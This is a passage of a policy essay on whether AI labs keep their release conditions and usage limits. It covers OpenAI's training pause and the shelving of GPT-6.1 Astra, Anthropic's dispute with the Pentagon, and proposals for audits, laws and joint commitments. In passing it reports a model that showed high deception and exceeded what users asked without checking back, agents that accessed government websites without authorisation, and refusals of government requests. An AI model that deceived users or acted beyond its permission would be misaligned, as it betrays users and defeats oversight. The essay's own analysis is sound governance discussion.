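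OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training after tightening security and cutting off internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause had lasted up to four weeks. OpenAI had used its own strongest models to attack the new barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the weaknesses they found, including new routes to the internet. This check was more demanding than declaring the environment safe, but OpenAI's condition for resuming was that it felt confident, and OpenAI itself decided when that condition was met.

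Three days into that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. It "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

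OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of a lab giving up a product on safety grounds. OpenAI had built the model and set a launch month, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that people expected a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. It is less clear which rule the model broke. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception. OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model with Astra's cyber abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", meaning it must reliably behave as its developers intend, so the model may have failed that test. But without a published pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the model fell far short or whether OpenAI would have released it in a calmer month.

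OpenAI also still had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and beat models from Anthropic and Google in most of OpenAI's own comparisons, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026). The day after the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's safety report. The company later released smaller GPT-6.1 models.

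The next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers who had expected a better Astra in October waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the model had stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, which OpenAI warned might interfere with some legitimate security research.

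Some early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. Late changes can also matter for safety, because test results from an earlier version may not apply to the one customers get.

| Case | What the lab held back | For how long | Outcome |
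|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nothing | – | Narrowed, if employees' account of the rushed tests is right |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release without stricter safeguards | No known delay | Kept |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General access | About two months, until a safer version | Kept, though Anthropic's written policy did not require it |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Some training, the release and advanced cyber abilities | Release began, to a limited group, 27 days after the first warning | Kept |
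| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole model | Permanently; a successor followed in November | Kept, but under an unpublished standard |

### Rule, reputation or business

By holding back in 2026, OpenAI slowed its research, used computing power for monitoring and gave up a finished model while its rivals kept selling theirs. If leads are as short as Amodei estimates, four weeks is a large part of a lead. The simplest explanation is that people at OpenAI thought the models were dangerous and acted on that belief.

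But a company that cared only about its reputation and legal position might have done much the same. The Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI's security a national story, and the company was already facing lawsuits over other harms to users. The second pause and the cancellation came within four days of each other. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also apologised to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without authorisation in June (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Releasing a model known for deception would have been reckless that week, even on purely commercial grounds. Customers do not want an agent that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been a poor product.

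Under California's law on safety frameworks, OpenAI could have faced penalties as well as criticism if it had released Astra without safeguards it considered sufficient. The August slowdown is therefore evidence about a promise backed by some outside enforcement, and a promise without that backing might not have held as well.

A single cancellation can be weak evidence that a company follows a binding rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks OpenAI is equally likely to follow a binding rule or to do whatever best protects the company. In a week like that one, the first kind of company might cancel a deceptive model 90% of the time and the second kind 75% of the time. A cancellation should then raise the observer's confidence in a binding rule only from 50% to about 55%. In a quiet month, when the second kind would cancel only 20% of the time, a cancellation should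 raise that confidence from 50% to about 82%.

The most useful evidence would come from cases that involved no scandal. OpenAI has described one such case. Staff using an internal model built to work on its own for long periods noticed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. This suggests that OpenAI does sometimes stop without public pressure, although a company loses much less by suspending limited internal use than by cancelling a launch.

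Several kinds of record would help outsiders to tell a binding rule from a convenient decision:

- a pass mark that the lab set before it saw the model's results, and that it did not change afterwards;
- the safety advisers' written recommendation, with its date, and whether executives had wanted to go ahead;
- launch plans, customer contracts or reserved computing power showing that the model was otherwise ready to sell;
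- the results of the lab's ordinary quality tests, which would show whether it would have dropped the model anyway;
- decisions about similar models when the lab had no recent incident, lawsuit or investigation to worry about.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the only public information on this list is the planned October launch, which is part of the third item. OpenAI could publish most of the rest without helping attackers. Even then, the record would not cover the hardest case, in which a lab has fallen behind, a rival has just released something better, and the model the lab was counting on to catch up fails the test. OpenAI was not in that position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had a newly released and highly competitive model on sale.

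## AI labs' limits on military use

Some labs also restrict how armed forces may use a model after its release. These limits have faced pressure from a customer, the US government, which wanted them removed. Pressure of this kind played no part in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Google and OpenAI drop their limits

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still help armed forces with work such as cybersecurity and training.

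In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have given up little by following its principles.

Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons. This fits the prediction that open repeal is more common when a company can point to rivals. Google's employees also had less power to stop the change than in 2018. In 2024, the company had dismissed about 50 people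 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when The Intercept noticed that the phrase was gone. OpenAI had said it rewrote the policy to make it clearer. It said it wanted to allow national security work that suited its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. That aim would have justified an exception for defensive work, but OpenAI removed the whole ban on military use and kept only a narrower ban on developing or using weapons. By the end of 2024 it was working with Anduril, an arms maker, on defences against drones.

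### Anthropic refuses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest record of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

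These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it. The Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years.

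The dispute then developed quickly:

- In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.
- On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.
- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
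- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally found Anthropic to be a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

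Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic kept its two limits; it would presumably have signed if it had given them up. But it had already offered to give up most of its other limits, which narrowed its military restrictions overall. The two sides were still exchanging drafts after the deadline, so nobody can tell whether a final agreement would have weakened the two remaining limits as well.

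### What "lawful" would have allowed

The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would have lost anything by conceding to the other over Anthropic's limits on these uses.

Anthropic replied that the law allows more than the Pentagon's assurance suggested. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. Anthropic also thought Claude was too unreliable for such weapons, even if they were legal.

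The Pentagon objected to a company having any say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that an important supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for commanders. Michael said, for example, that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them for permission whenever it wanted an exception. An officer with ten minutes to decide cannot wait for executives to discuss an exception.

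Michael was also troubled by an Anthropic executive's question about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the question to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ultimatum expired that the company did not object to that use.

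The Pentagon most feared that Claude might stop working in the middle of an operation. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Government lawyers repeatedly cited one incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

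Anthropic showed that it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might build something harmful into the next version. Any AI supplier could do this, and testing might not catch it.

The fear of a sudden refusal is reasonable, but it is a poor argument against these two limits. Refusals come from how a company trains its model, not from the contract, so the Pentagon would have faced that risk even if Anthropic had signed. The Pentagon had a simpler argument, that it could choose a supplier whose terms it preferred. Anthropic never disputed that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

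### What rival labs agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The extracts OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added within days that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

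OpenAI said its contract fixed the rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not later loosen the limits by changing its policy. It also kept control of its own safeguards and would involve staff with security clearances. But the existing policy already allowed officials to approve autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's limit on weapons seems to add little to the Pentagon's own rules. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his company's place, but the published wording partly supports his criticism on weapons.

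xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, Axios reported in February. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of Google employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. A similar protest had produced the pledge of 2018, but this time Google went ahead.

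These agreements weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Still, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used Claude in the opening attacks, as the phase-out period allowed. The Pentagon was therefore relying on Claude in combat while preparing to declare it a security risk. That reliance undermines the claim that Claude was too dangerous to use, although a military may have no safe way to replace its software in the first hours of a war.

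### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Broadband Breakfast reported that the administration then removed its labels from the company and let officials and contractors keep using Claude.

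In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war. The war therefore counted against Anthropic before the judges had decided whether the designation was legal.

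Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed after worrying about attacks on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
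| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function to, take data from, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes, in effect | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Did no harm, since Anthropic could respond later |

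The difference between the laws explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a company sells the army trucks that cannot exceed 60 miles an hour, and says so in the brochure. Lin would not call the company a saboteur, because section 3252 covers hidden attacks and the company hid nothing. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's critique, reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, the company has controlled how the truck works in order to deny the army a higher speed. Its good intentions are irrelevant, because the definition, as Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

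The judges disagreed about free speech even though the same Constitution applies in both cities. Michael's four-page assessment gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic, including its contract terms, its question about the military operation and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin gave most weight to the complaint about the press, while the majority in Washington gave most weight to the contract. Lin also had to judge broader measures, including Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Those measures are harder to explain as a dispute over one clause. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

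Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling in Washington. She thought that "manipulate" should imply deception, since it appears in a list beginning with sabotage, and that Congress had not meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. That pressure is the ruling's most important effect on other labs. Outside enforcement usually holds companies to their promises, but here the government punished Anthropic for keeping one.

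Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted in late November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are modest evidence without a count of the requests the court turned down. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

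### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average, while the company's annualised revenue in February was about $14 billion. The government's wider punishment threatened much more of that revenue. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

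Anthropic told Judge Lin's court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. By September it said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are the company's own estimates, and a larger loss helped its case in court.

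The refusal also attracted customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Trump's order. In early March, Anthropic said that its free users had increased by more than 60% since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled that year. Some of this growth came before the dispute, so it is unclear how much the refusal caused.

A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. At that rate, Anthropic would need roughly 420,000 extra subscribers to replace $100 million a year from the Pentagon, which is plausible for a popular app, but more than eight million to replace $2 billion. The publicity could therefore have made up for the lost agreement, but probably not for the full punishment.

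| Limit | Who could lift it | Pressure | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons | Google's executives | Defence contracts; international competition | June 2018 to February 2025 | Repealed |
| OpenAI: no military use | OpenAI's executives | Demand for national security work | Until January 2024 | Repealed with little publicity; a ban on weapons remained |
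| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic's executives | An ultimatum, exclusion from defence work and a war | From the start of its Pentagon work to at least December 2026 | Kept |
| Anthropic: most other limits on the Pentagon | Anthropic's executives | Contract negotiations | Until the talks that began in autumn 2025 | Narrowed |

### One promise dropped and another kept

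On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which withdrew the company's promise to pause. Two days later it refused to give up its military limits. The same executives made both decisions, so a difference in character cannot explain why Anthropic kept one commitment and dropped the other.

The amount of business each commitment put at risk is part of the explanation. A pause could have stopped Anthropic from building the models that bring in almost all its revenue. The military limits ruled out two uses that it did not want to sell, and at first they endangered only one agreement. By 26 February, however, Amodei knew that Hegseth might shut Anthropic out of all defence work, and he still refused to drop the limits. The small initial risk may explain why the company set them, but not why it kept them after the threat.

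The two commitments also depended on rivals to different degrees. Anthropic had argued that pausing alone would achieve little if other labs kept going. But it objected to autonomous weapons because Claude might kill the wrong people, and that risk is the same whether or not rivals are willing to sell their models. The difference is less clear for surveillance, since the Pentagon could use another company's model to watch the same people.

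The circumstances of the decision probably mattered too. Anthropic could revise its pause promise on its own schedule, before any model had triggered it, and give reasons that many readers would accept. Hegseth demanded a yes or no by Friday afternoon, while the press followed the dispute. In Schelling's terms, Anthropic had staked its reputation on a publicly known limit. If Amodei had given way, employees and customers would have known exactly what the company had conceded and to whom. He might also have expected further demands.

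Conviction may have been as important as any of this. Repeated-game theory does not easily explain why a company would keep a limit when its rivals have accepted looser terms and the government is punishing it for refusing. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company in a lawsuit has every reason to say this, but Anthropic had already turned down the Pentagon when it did. It had also once presented its promise to pause as central to its purpose, so conviction alone does not show which of its remaining commitments would survive a similar test.

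## Ways to make a lab's release condition harder to drop

Conviction probably helped Anthropic keep its military limits, but governments and customers cannot inspect a company's convictions, and a new chief executive may not share them. Governments and customers have more reason to rely on a release condition if dropping it would cost the lab money or if someone outside the lab has a say. Lawmakers and labs have tried or proposed several ways to create these constraints.

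### Laws that enforce a lab's own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 makes a lab's published safety framework legally enforceable. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits.

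New York came closer to creating its own release bar. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban.

The European Union's AI Act covers the largest general-purpose models, and a lab can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories must define in advance how much risk is acceptable and may proceed with a model only if its risk stays within that limit.

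| Rule | What the lab must do | May it rewrite its framework? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Yes, with published reasons | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
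| EU AI Act and code of practice, with fines since August 2026 | Define acceptable risk and stay within it | Yes, but it must send the new version to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In February 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year, or $1 million in less than 40 minutes. A single $1 million fine in California would hardly affect its decision about a major release, though the publicity might. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would have been $420 million.

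A lab that must follow its own promises also has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts as its framework under California law, bars OpenAI from deploying a model without further safeguards if the model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. California could penalise OpenAI for ignoring its own conclusion that a model is too risky, but would find it much harder to penalise OpenAI for judging the risk poorly.

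European rules seem to have had one clear effect on what OpenAI's documents cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its newer document covers "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that signatories to the EU code must assess. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, so the document doesn't attach much of a release condition to this risk.

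Legislators could write the danger thresholds themselves, but they might choose badly. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that a hasty law may entrench ineffective rules, while a late one may leave people exposed. California responded by letting companies design their safeguards and having officials check the results. If a law had copied Anthropic's 2023 threshold for models that can replicate themselves, every lab might still be following a rule that Anthropic abandoned a year later. This objection is weaker against laws that specify who makes the decision and what evidence they must see, because those rules go out of date more slowly than a test does.

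### Who decides whether a model is too dangerous

OpenAI's and Anthropic's executives judge whether their own models have met the conditions for release. Judging leniently is riskier for them if an outsider can read the evidence, especially if the outsider can also publish a disagreement. But the executives still make the final decision unless an outsider can block the release.

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The testing group METR agreed to assess the company in October. A month later it reported that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress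 has doubled, so people outside the company now have an independent estimate to compare with its own. But METR cannot stop a release, and Anthropic let it in voluntarily.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But access alone may not be enough. The SEC knew that Lehman was over its limits and did nothing.

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditors can also look for a lenient one. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 70% chance of approving a borderline model. A lab that can quietly consult all three has a 97% chance of finding at least one who will approve it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. When the researchers assigned auditors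 at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories also polluted less. Judging whether an AI model is deceptive is harder than measuring smoke, but it would be simple to change who hires the auditor in the same way.

Government testers do not depend on labs for fees. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine some models before release, but they work largely by agreement with the labs and have no general power to forbid a launch. They also recruit from the same small group of experts as the labs. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread knowledge,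 but an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab may hesitate to embarrass it.

### How nuclear operators came to police each other

The American nuclear industry has one of the most successful systems of mutual inspection. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of that year, electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

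About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has presented them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under federal law, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, the owners of every other reactor have to contribute. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another disaster anywhere could have closed the whole industry.

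INPO also had a regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the company's chief executive and president left within months. INPO might not have achieved this alone, since it had known about problems at the plant for years.

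In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical figure was zero, according to INPO's chief executive at the time. Stricter regulation and longer experience must account for some of the improvement. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

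AI labs have some of the same shared interest. Amodei wrote that every lab should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it, and he wants labs in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards. A body like INPO could write those standards and inspect labs against them. But most nuclear companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share their methods without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and may not want each other's engineers on site. Labs also don't have to buy insurance before they release a model. Without backing from insurers or a regulator, an AI version of INPO could easily resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, when members improved more slowly than non-members.

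### Promises made together

A joint promise could relieve each lab of the fear of being the only one to wait. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and OpenAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span. They did not agree on how much slower. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors.

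Both companies have since held something back, which partly answers him. His suspicion is still reasonable, because large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small one. SB 53 reduces this danger by exempting companies below a revenue threshold from its heaviest duties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the opposite objection, that an industry racing for customers and investors should not regulate itself. He points out that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his own company was winning it.

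On 29 September, President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the results. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce these promises. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

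In early December the companies accepted dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December, each company should have a team to monitor model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

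The dates make the accord more useful, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the companies have not said when the auditors must finish, and the published commitments don't make a release depend on the findings, so a lab could keep every promise in the accord and still launch a model that its auditor thought dangerous. Anthropic has a further reason for caution, because Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for calling the company a security risk, is a vice chair of the task force overseeing the accord.

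The accord has a precedent in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Companies intended to keep those commitments until regulations covered the same issues, but more than three years later, Congress has not passed such rules. The new accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

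Amodei tried to speed this up in November with five principles for a federal law: required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside every lab, a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors, and government involvement in the pace of development. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The difference roughly indicates how much more restraint the company would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats, who are more interested in regulation, take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist, and the president can veto a bill.

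In OpenAI's own proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on a series of limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is roughly a shared deployment bar, though it could restrict development as well as release.

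The labs would need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 just before seeing each one. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 256, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same score as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models score lower, so labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had the right safeguards.

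However, a lab could comply with the perplexity limit while making its model more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

| Commitment or proposal | What it would hold back | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to slow down, 12 September | Development in general, by no stated amount | No |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing directly | No; Trump called it "morally binding" |
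| Amodei's principles, November | Use of new models to build their successors, among other things | No; Anthropic follows a shorter wait voluntarily |
| OpenAI's shared limits, 30 November | Models above an agreed capability, until safeguards are ready | No; the labs have not agreed on a measure |

American antitrust law makes a binding private agreement between labs difficult, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be illegally restricting trade. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse". A broad exemption could let the labs discuss prices or shut out newcomers while claiming to discuss safety. The vaccine makers faced less antitrust risk in 2020 because their joint pledge followed standards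 that a regulator had set. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every lab would also avoid the problem, since the labs would not have to agree with one another.

No American law would bind Chinese labs. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Two successive 90-day waits could use up as much as six months of that lead. They would probably use up less, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits, but the lead still limits how long any such arrangement could last.

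### Lawsuits and consumer protection

A lab has more reason to keep its bar if it will have to pay for the harm a dangerous model causes. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. OpenAI also faces a class action over the incident. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in that case argue that OpenAI cannot avoid responsibility by saying its agents acted autonomously. If the courts agree, other labs will not be able to use that defense either.

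Liability works less well for the disasters that release conditions are mainly meant to prevent. Suppose a release would earn a lab $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the lab could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payout would be only $1 billion, so it would still profit from the release. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to inspect the lab first. But when insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine in 1976, Congress took over the risk, and a government that badly wanted a model could do the same.

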